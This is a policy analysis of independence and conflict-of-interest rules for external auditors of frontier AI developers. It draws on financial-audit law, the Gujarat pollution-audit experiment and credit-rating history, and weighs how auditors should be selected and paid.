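Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme to give supplementary training to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Many academics already have much of the technical skill an audit needs, and students could use the income and experience. The pool of academics is also large, and Brundage and colleagues think it may be difficult to supply enough *disinterested* auditors quickly enough without it.

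The word "disinterested" is the most contestable part of this argument. A professor with a permanent post risks little by annoying a developer, but a doctoral student who hopes to work for that developer in two years may be more cautious than a salaried auditor. Academics may also depend on companies for research grants or free use of models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the revolving-door problem but do not resolve it.

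University researchers also face practical obstacles to auditing. Students need to publish, but much of what an auditor sees is confidential. A developer may give two weeks' notice of an audit in the middle of exam season. Researchers also rarely learn how to interview a reluctant executive through their university work.

These are good reasons to give academics defined technical roles on a team that an experienced auditor leads, and to ask students about their job plans. They don't justify a minimum number of years, which would exclude fearless people along with cautious ones.

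### Age rules and the law

In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers and job applicants aged 40 or over, at employers with at least 20 employees. An audit firm of that size that refused to hire anyone over 60 would break the law unless it could show that age was a genuine requirement of the job, which is a narrow exception. The Act would allow a minimum age of 30, because it lets employers prefer older people to younger ones, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004). Some states go further. California's law, for example, applies to employers with as few as five employees.

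The Act generally does not cover independent contractors, and an external auditor is usually a contractor to the developer. If a developer rejects an audit firm because its lead auditor is 63, the Act probably gives her no claim against the developer. If her own firm, with 30 employees, takes her off the job to please the developer, she may have a claim against the firm. Courts look at who controls the work, so calling someone a contractor does not by itself make them one, and an embedded evaluator could be harder to classify than a visiting one. A state agency that sets conditions for registration is not normally the auditors' employer either, so the Act may not cover an age limit in the registration rules.

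A cap on experience can have much the same effect as a cap on age. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer challenged a job advertisement that asked for at least three and no more than seven years' experience. A federal appeals court ruled that outside applicants could not use the Age Discrimination in Employment Act to challenge a policy merely because it had a worse effect on older people. An employer in that court's area may therefore be able to use an experience cap that screens out older applicants, even though it could not openly set an age limit.

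The European Union's Directive 2000/78 is broader than US law. It protects younger people as well as older ones, and it gives contractors more protection because it covers access to self-employment and to occupations. A rule that treats people differently by age must have a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. The directive names minimum conditions of age or professional experience among the rules that can be justified, but any such rule must still meet that test. Because experience predicts performance only weakly, a ten-year minimum for every member of an audit team would be hard to defend as necessary.

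The EU's Court of Justice also examined whether an age limit was consistent in *Petersen* (2010), a case about a German rule that stopped dentists from working in the public insurance system after the age of 68. The court held that protecting patients from declining skill could not justify the rule if dentists outside that system could practise at any age. An age limit for auditors of frontier models would face a similar objection if people of the same age could still certify AI in medical devices.

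### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for an accreditation process with "clear minimum benchmarks" for auditors. A clear minimum doesn't have to be a number of years of experience, and a regulator that does want a number can make it less strict in several ways.

An equivalent-experience route lets applicants who lack the required years qualify on other evidence. This would help career changers and self-taught researchers most. However, the assessors who decide what counts as equivalent may favour people with familiar CVs. A published list of equivalents reduces their discretion. The list could include passing the work sample, so that applicants who can show the skill would not need the required years.

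Supervised roles let people without the full qualification do part of the work. Brundage and colleagues would allow non-accredited people to take on limited tasks such as technical analysis, partly to train them. RSI, a certification body, already has a similar role, according to a job advertisement on Teal. Its technical experts advise audit teams on AI but cannot grade failings or sign the report as team leader. They can become auditors after training, a competence assessment and audits under observation. However, RSI asks for at least seven years' experience, in fields such as AI governance and data governance, even for this supporting role. A supervised role opens the profession to newcomers only if its entry requirement is low and there are enough qualified leads to supervise them.

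Provisional status suits new organisations better than new individuals. A regulator could approve a new audit firm for a year, limit it to narrower audits, and have a second auditor repeat part of its work before granting full approval. Unlike a supervised auditor, a provisional one can sign conclusions, so its mistakes reach the public sooner. Another risk is that renewal becomes automatic when auditors are scarce. Government could do part of the evaluation work while independent organisations build capacity. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she is working on a bill that would arrange this.

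A threshold that applies only to lead auditors does much less damage than one that applies to everybody. Suppose that 30% of able people meet a threshold and that an audit needs six specialists. If meeting the threshold were unrelated to specialism, fewer than one in 1,000 otherwise suitable teams would consist entirely of people who meet it, whereas 30% would have a qualifying lead if the lead were chosen at random. An experience requirement is also best justified for the lead. A lead-only threshold lets students and newcomers join audits, though it still prevents a gifted 29-year-old who is ready to lead from doing so.

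An expiry date makes a regulator reconsider the rule. Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a list of relevant experience may soon be out of date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) goes further and argues that issuing fixed audit standards can do harm. It proposes a permanent board that keeps revising them. An experience threshold also becomes easier to meet as the field ages. A five-year minimum in frontier evaluation, which very few people can meet in late 2026, would by 2030 admit everyone who started in 2025 and stayed, so it could stop being selective within one legislative cycle.

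An expiry date doesn't help people the rule excludes before it expires, so it works best alongside one of the other designs. A cautious regulator might require two or three years of relevant experience for leads only, accept a strong work sample in place of that experience, and let the requirement lapse after two years unless test results show that people who meet it find more faults than those who don't.

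## Ties that compromise an auditor

An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares in the company or have friends or job prospects there. Financial auditing has the most detailed rules on such ties. The US rules come mainly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public.

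The SEC's general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. METR's policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, has a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a conflict. Such tests can catch ties that nobody anticipated. But auditors usually apply them to themselves, and most people consider their own conflicts harmless. The SEC therefore adds specific prohibitions, many with numerical limits. So does Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU.

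### Shares and options

If an evaluator holds $500,000 of a developer's shares and her report would lower their price by 5%, publishing it would cost her $25,000. Options can lose a larger share of their value. If she has an option to buy shares at $90 and they trade at $100, a 5% fall halves the profit she would make by exercising it immediately. If she holds shares in a rival developer, she might instead profit from a harsh report.

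Under SEC rules, an audit firm loses its independence if the firm, anyone on the audit team, or that person's spouse or dependant directly owns even one share or option in the client. They may invest in a diversified fund that holds the client's shares, as long as they own no more than 5% of the fund.

Auditors can easily comply with a ban on owning shares in the auditee when those shares trade on a stock exchange. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier developers are private companies, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. They also worry that excluding every expert who owns shares would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding any direct equity in the auditee and require them to disclose indirect ties. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them.

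Requiring only disclosure is probably too lenient for a specialist whose work decides the result. A capability tester with shares in the developer could settle for weak prompts, and the lead might never notice. Disclosure may also do little to protect readers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Estimating the value of coins is very different from auditing an AI system, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

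Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is stricter. It bars anyone with a "significant financial interest" in a developer, held directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. The policy sets no threshold for "significant".

### Fee dependence

An auditor that earns most of its income from one client may have to lay off staff if it loses that client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions usually see a risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. British rules use a 10% threshold for listed companies, and a firm that expects to exceed it regularly cannot take the audit. The international ethics code for accountants uses 15% for listed companies and normally requires the auditor to step down after five consecutive years above it.

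A specialist AI auditor would struggle to meet either limit. If its only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord and each paid the same, each would supply 16.7% of its income. It would need seven equal clients, at 14.3% each, to meet the higher limit and ten to meet the lower one. Real clients don't pay equal amounts, and if one of the six paid twice as much as each of the others, it would supply 29%.

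An auditor with six equal clients would need to earn 10% of its income from other work to keep each client at 15%, and 40% to keep each at 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, but don't propose one.

Confidentiality rules could make auditors more dependent on the developers they audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. A large firm could run separate teams if the rule applied only to individuals, but a rule that applied to whole organisations might leave a small firm getting all its income from a single developer.

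Limits on client fees also miss other kinds of support. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the developers themselves, so none of this money would have counted toward a cap on client fees. Because the donors decide separately, they have less influence than a single client with a contract would, but many of them presumably have a stake in how well Anthropic does. METR gets free access from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*, and a fee cap wouldn't count that either.

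### Consulting for the auditee

The best-known warning about auditors consulting for their clients comes from financial auditing. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts in partnerships run by its finance chief and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was checking controls that its own staff had helped to run.

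In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters. Bass was an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Andersen's work for Enron as proof that financial dependence undermines oversight. But the $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a limit of 10% of firm revenue would not have caught the problem. It was Andersen's Houston office that depended on Enron, its largest client. A fee limit for AI auditors should therefore apply to the team or office as well as the whole firm.

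Sarbanes-Oxley bans audit firms from selling eight named kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, and internal audit. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires that the auditor has not sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and that it promises not to do so in the 12 months after it.

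Research on financial auditors gives these bans only modest support:

- Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors.
- DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a distressed company might fail.
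- Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with others that didn't. They found no reliable link with systems design or internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned.

All three studies compared companies before the ban, so none of them measured the ban's effect. The remaining argument for the ban is that outsiders distrust an auditor who also sells advice, and that a company can usually buy the advice from someone else. The second point is weaker in AI, where few firms can audit or advise.

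Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's work with businesses as an advantage because that work shows how companies use AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On the day of that announcement, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations. It says evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools would probably break that condition. Under wording like Article 37's, Accenture could argue that selling AI tools is unrelated to testing whether the models are safe.

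Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises the problem of self-review. If Goodfire helps debug a training run and later audits the resulting model, it will be judging its own work.

### Past and future jobs

A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues or have to assess something she built. Under SEC rules, someone who leaves a company for its audit firm can never take part in an audit of any period in which she worked for the company, though the rules set no fixed waiting period.

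Under Sarbanes-Oxley, if a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the whole audit firm must wait a year before it can audit that client again. This rule, which has no equivalent in California's AB 1405, gives the firm a reason to watch for staff who are too friendly with a client.

Evaluators' own rules can be looser still. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, because its employment question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors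 to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The evidence on whether job moves cause bias comes from finance and is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found more signs of managed earnings at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that the prospect of private work seemed, overall, to make them tougher, perhaps because private law firms want lawyers who have shown they can win. An AI developer might likewise want evaluators who have shown their skill, but an evaluator negotiating a salary could hardly count on that.

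The right waiting period is hard to set in AI. A developer can release more than one generation of models in twelve months, yet it may use an engineer's training code for much longer. A rule could combine AB 1405's 12-month gap with a permanent bar on auditing one's own work.

Even 12 months may exclude too many people in a small field. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads. For example, an engineer who recently left OpenAI could explain to the auditors how its logging system works without deciding whether the logs support OpenAI's claims.

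A blanket objection to past employment can also be a pretext. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House asked to resign days after he began leading the US government's model-testing unit. Some officials thought the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. A written rule with a fixed cooling-off period would have made the decision easier to defend or to challenge.

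### Long acquaintance and rotation

Auditors who return to the same company year after year learn where to look for problems, but they may also stop questioning people they have come to like. Sarbanes-Oxley limits the lead and reviewing partners on a financial audit to five years in a row, and SEC rules then bar them from auditing that client for another five, though their firm can stay. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act limits the auditing organisation itself to ten consecutive years with one platform.

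The evidence for rotation, again from financial auditing, is weaker than the popularity of these rules suggests. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used American regulators' data and found no decline in audit quality as partners approached five years with a client, and little benefit from new partners. In China, however, *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the old partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

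Changing the whole audit firm has a clearer drawback. Italy required companies to do so every nine years, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that accounts were of lower quality in a new auditor's first three years than in later ones.

A ten-year limit would have no effect on AI evaluators for some time, since METR's work only began in 2022. Evaluators get to know a company's staff faster than that. METR lists four reviews or tests of Anthropic's safety work between October 2025 and May 2026, and an embedded evaluator may see the staff every day. In the last of those reviews, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not "adequately support its conclusion" on automated research and criticised the report's analytical rigour. Familiarity had not stopped METR from publishing this criticism, though one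 critical review can't rule out bias.

Koivula and Tlaie want to rotate assessors after a set period. In a field with so few organisations, rotating individuals is better than rotating firms because the firm keeps what it has learned. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors at power plants after at most seven years. The Chinese result also suggests an easier option. If the outgoing partner was more careful because a successor would soon read the files, a second reviewer might have much the same effect without any rotation.

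### Owners, investors and donors

The SEC does not let a company hold any direct investment in its audit firm, and the company's officers and directors cannot own more than 5% of that firm. The concern is that an owner can replace the audit firm's managers or cut off its funding.

These limits cover ties to the auditee but not to its rivals. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The announcements don't say whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. If it does, people might suspect Goodfire of being too hard on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which treat a company as relevant if it makes a competing product. A panel member with ties to that company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

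Donors are harder to classify than owners. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. Such a donor may never mention a particular audit, but an evaluator that needs another grant next year knows roughly what its donors own and believe. A rule could require evaluators to name every donor who provides more than a set share of their income, and to list that donor's known stakes in developers.

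### A legal definition in use: New York City

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. The law calls for an "independent auditor", and the city's rules define one as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the software
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the software's vendor at any point during the audit
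- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

The definition is short, and an outsider could check most of it. But it has no fee limit and no waiting period for someone who left the vendor after working on a different product. It also doesn't require the auditor to be competent.

Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 have been scarce. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. For *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed. The city had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential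 ones.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and some organisations in the market offered quite different services under the same name. They also found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

These studies are mostly a warning about scope and enforcement. Too few audits are public to tell whether auditors who met the definition were less biased. The interviews suggest that a list of forbidden ties leaves the auditor's role unclear unless the rule also defines an audit.

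### Effective altruism and strong prior commitments

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good. Many of its supporters consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Its charities have funded several evaluation groups, and some evaluators belong to the movement.

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that these links had nearly made outside evaluators unacceptable to President Trump, whose officials were sceptical of the groups' ideological leanings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". He has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Sacks had already accused an Anthropic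 co-founder in 2025 of using "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, and thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the dangers they described.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Curi reports a personal objection, that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers the objection to that investigation, but the marriage would be a conflict of interest in any new assessment of OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit.

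The critics worry that evaluators who are too close to Anthropic will go easy on it, and that evaluators who are convinced AI is dangerous will be hard on every developer. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against the first bias but not the second, because an evaluator who expected danger might well demand more proof of safety.

A belief isn't normally a conflict of interest, since nobody pays the believer for a particular finding. The US National Academies, which convene expert panels to advise the government, distinguished bias from conflict of interest in their 2003 policy. They treated a strong viewpoint as a possible bias to balance with other viewpoints on the panel, and disqualified people only if they seemed unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Auditor criteria have no numerical limit to borrow for beliefs.

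Belief is harder to separate from financial interest when an auditor's job is tied to a belief. An organisation whose donors give because they fear AI has a financial interest, since it could lose money by publishing reassuring results. A consultancy also has a financial interest in finding AI safe enough to sell. A regulator can ask about both interests without asking about anyone's beliefs.

Screening people by belief would also be unfair and, for an American public agency, legally risky. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a government's regular contractors from losing work over their political associations. Excluding everyone who thinks AI could be catastrophic would leave the work to people who had concluded the opposite, and they have a prior commitment too. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to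 embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them report where they disagree. Auditors can also write down what results would change their minds before they begin testing.

### Exclude, restrict or disclose

A rule-maker could handle all these ties with one procedure. Someone other than the auditee and the person with the tie should apply it, before work starts and again if anything changes.

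1. Ask whether the person or firm would gain or lose from a particular conclusion, feel pressure from someone who would, or have to judge their own work. If not, **disclose** the tie if a reasonable outsider would want to know about it.
2. If so, ask whether they can end the tie first, for example by selling shares or withdrawing from job talks. If they can, they should do so and disclose that it existed.
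3. If they can't, ask whether the tie affects only part of the audit and whether someone without it can check the work. If both are true, **restrict** the person to a suitable role.
4. Otherwise, **exclude** them.

The table applies the procedure to some invented cases.

| Tie | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The proposed lead owns shares in the auditee that she cannot sell | Exclude from the lead role and from decisive tests; allow narrow technical help that others check |
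| A tester has an index fund that includes the auditee's parent company | Disclose |
| One developer supplies 40% of the audit firm's income | Exclude the firm from auditing it, unless the regulator has set a higher limit for a new firm |
| The firm designed the safeguard under audit | Exclude from any audit of that safeguard; restrict to other parts only if another lead signs the report |
| An engineer left the auditee five months ago | Restrict to a narrow task outside her old work |
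| An evaluator is discussing a job with the auditee | Exclude until the talks end |
| The lead's husband sits on the auditee's board | Exclude the lead |
| A rival developer owns 8% of the audit firm | Restrict the firm to tests that another organisation repeats; it does not write the overall conclusion |
| A specialist has argued publicly that AI development should slow down | Disclose; include someone with a different view |

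Sometimes everyone who can do an audit has a compromising tie. Brundage and colleagues accept that a small field may need exceptions. They want auditors to justify each one and disclose it prominently. A regulator that counted the exceptions each year could see whether the field had grown enough to stop allowing them.

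## Who selects and pays the auditor

An audit firm that wants its client to hire it again has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the client, sells it no consulting, employs none of its former staff and receives no threats from it. Suppose the firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and would otherwise expect to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the firm about $300,000 in expected profit. A cap on the share of income from one client limits how much the firm would be hurt by losing that client, but doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient.

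Letting the developer choose its auditor also lets it shop for a favourable opinion, even if money has no effect on anyone's judgement. If five honest auditors each have an independent 70% chance of objecting to a doubtful safety claim, one picked at random would object 70% of the time. But a developer that asks all five for their views before signing a contract has an 83% chance of finding at least one that wouldn't object.

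Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and that access to future models depends on a cooperative relationship with the developer. Auditors who want that access may therefore feel pressure to soften a finding, even if they charge nothing.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from environmental inspection. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

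From 1996, Gujarat required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

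The audits were unreliable. Auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audit requirement thrown out because the regulator wasn't following up, but lost.

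The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so it did not come from the plants.
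3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which readings the colleges would choose.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

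Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year (9 in 2009 and 15 in 2010). Duflo and colleagues found that the improvement held when they compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. Firms with the same certification reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so better qualifications alone may not produce honest audits.

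The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it cannot show how much any one of them achieved. Even the change in payment combined a new source of money with a fee almost twice the usual price. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. Duflo and colleagues also explain why the parts may depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks, and without re-checks a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. So a regulator that copied only the central pool shouldn't expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

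AI differs from factory pollution in ways that affect how well the system would transfer. A second team can re-measure the smoke from a boiler and compare the two readings. It could also rerun a fifth of an evaluator's capability tests on the same version of a model, but it has no equally simple way to re-check a judgement about whether managers ignored a warning. The engineering colleges never competed for audits of these plants, but an AI evaluator re-checking another's work might be checking a rival, so a government institute may be better placed to do the re-checking.

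Random assignment is also riskier when there are fewer companies to audit. In its first year, the new system covered 233 plants and used 18 audit firms, so no single assignment mattered much. With six frontier developers, a single assignment could send a team without a biologist to the company whose model poses the greatest biological risk. A regulator would have to choose at random only from teams qualified for the particular audit.

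Finally, the plants probably cut their pollution because the regulator could fine them, close them or have their electricity cut off. More truthful audits of AI developers might change little if no one acts on them.

### Credit ratings and the market for AI auditors

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues against a market of AI auditors by citing the history of credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If someone at an agency thought a security didn't deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that insisted on strict ratings would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

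Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that fit this account. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one rating agency's internal monitoring team had judged securities built from packaged debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

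Scholl criticises a plan in which the government would set safety standards and license independent verification organisations. Developers that opted in would each choose a verifier and gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl expects verifiers to check only the minimum that the government requires and to compete on speed and price, because a verifier that did more would take longer, charge more and lose clients. Under the version that Fathom promotes, a verifier that found a serious problem could also lose income by refusing certification, and it would have no more moderate penalty to impose.

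Customers may not press AI developers to hire strict auditors. A person buying a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire could hurt them, but a business that buys an AI system may suffer little of the harm if the same model helps someone attack a hospital. Scholl thinks some buyers would even welcome a developer with minimal oversight, as a sign that it focuses on features customers want.

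Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, partly agrees. He told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could become beholden to the large labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes a government licence that a verifier could lose for failing to uphold the standards. In the Transformer article to which Scholl was replying, Freedman argued that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and specialists would test whether a model met that standard. Competition is meant to reward the verifiers that develop better tests.

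Scholl replies that credit-rating agencies had government certification too. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certification, and that did not keep them honest. These cases are good evidence that a licence achieves little when the licensor rarely checks the work, but they don't show that it would fail if the licensor checked regularly. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a government could detect a lenient AI audit before it led to harm. In Gujarat, a technician with a sampling kit could detect a false reading within days. A lenient judgement that a model is safe might go unnoticed for years unless the regulator reruns the tests or gives the verifier a system with planted faults.

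Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign a credit rating agency to each new security built from packaged debt, but the final law called for a study first, and the SEC never introduced the system. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition between auditors that is supposed to improve their tests. This is right if auditors can compete only for clients. But a regulator could give more assignments, or better pay, to auditors that do well in re-checks and proficiency tests, so that they compete on accuracy. This would work only if the re-checks and proficiency tests measured accuracy well.

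A version of the plan is already before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, includes independent verification organisations. Fathom helped draft the bill. OpenAI's head of global affairs has told one of the sponsors that the company supports this part of it. A developer might support the plan because the plan is workable or because the developer expects to choose a lenient verifier.

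### What remains when the auditor takes no money

METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for its 2026 assessment of the Hugging Face incident, so it had no fee to lose by criticising the company. But OpenAI still decided whether the investigators could come in and for how long. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days on site at first, and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Investigators who need another invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Even so, METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic, which also controls METR's access to its models.

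Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but it faces a similar difficulty. The two plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating with OpenAI over access for the next assessment while it finishes its report on OpenAI's tests. According to thezvi, METR also has a second assessment pending, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, and METR and OpenAI still have to agree on its scope.

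Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe Balesni may tell an evaluator less, whoever pays the evaluator.

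Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors in other fields face similar pressures, but that mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight partly offset them. An AI evaluator with no legal right to follow-up access could at least ask for a written guarantee of it before starting work, so that the guarantee cannot depend on what the first report contains.

### Whom the accord's signatories have appointed

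The White House accord leaves each company to find its own auditor. The accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The six signatories have until the end of December 2026 to engage an auditor.

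In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says its assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire "support our commitments" under the accord. That wording does not identify any of the four as its auditor under the accord. METR's policy and Transluce's terms rule out payment, but it is less clear what, if anything, OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. If that report is accurate, the prospect of another offer could influence Goodfire's owners more than an assessment fee would.

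Working without a fee has not guaranteed auditors enough access, either. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

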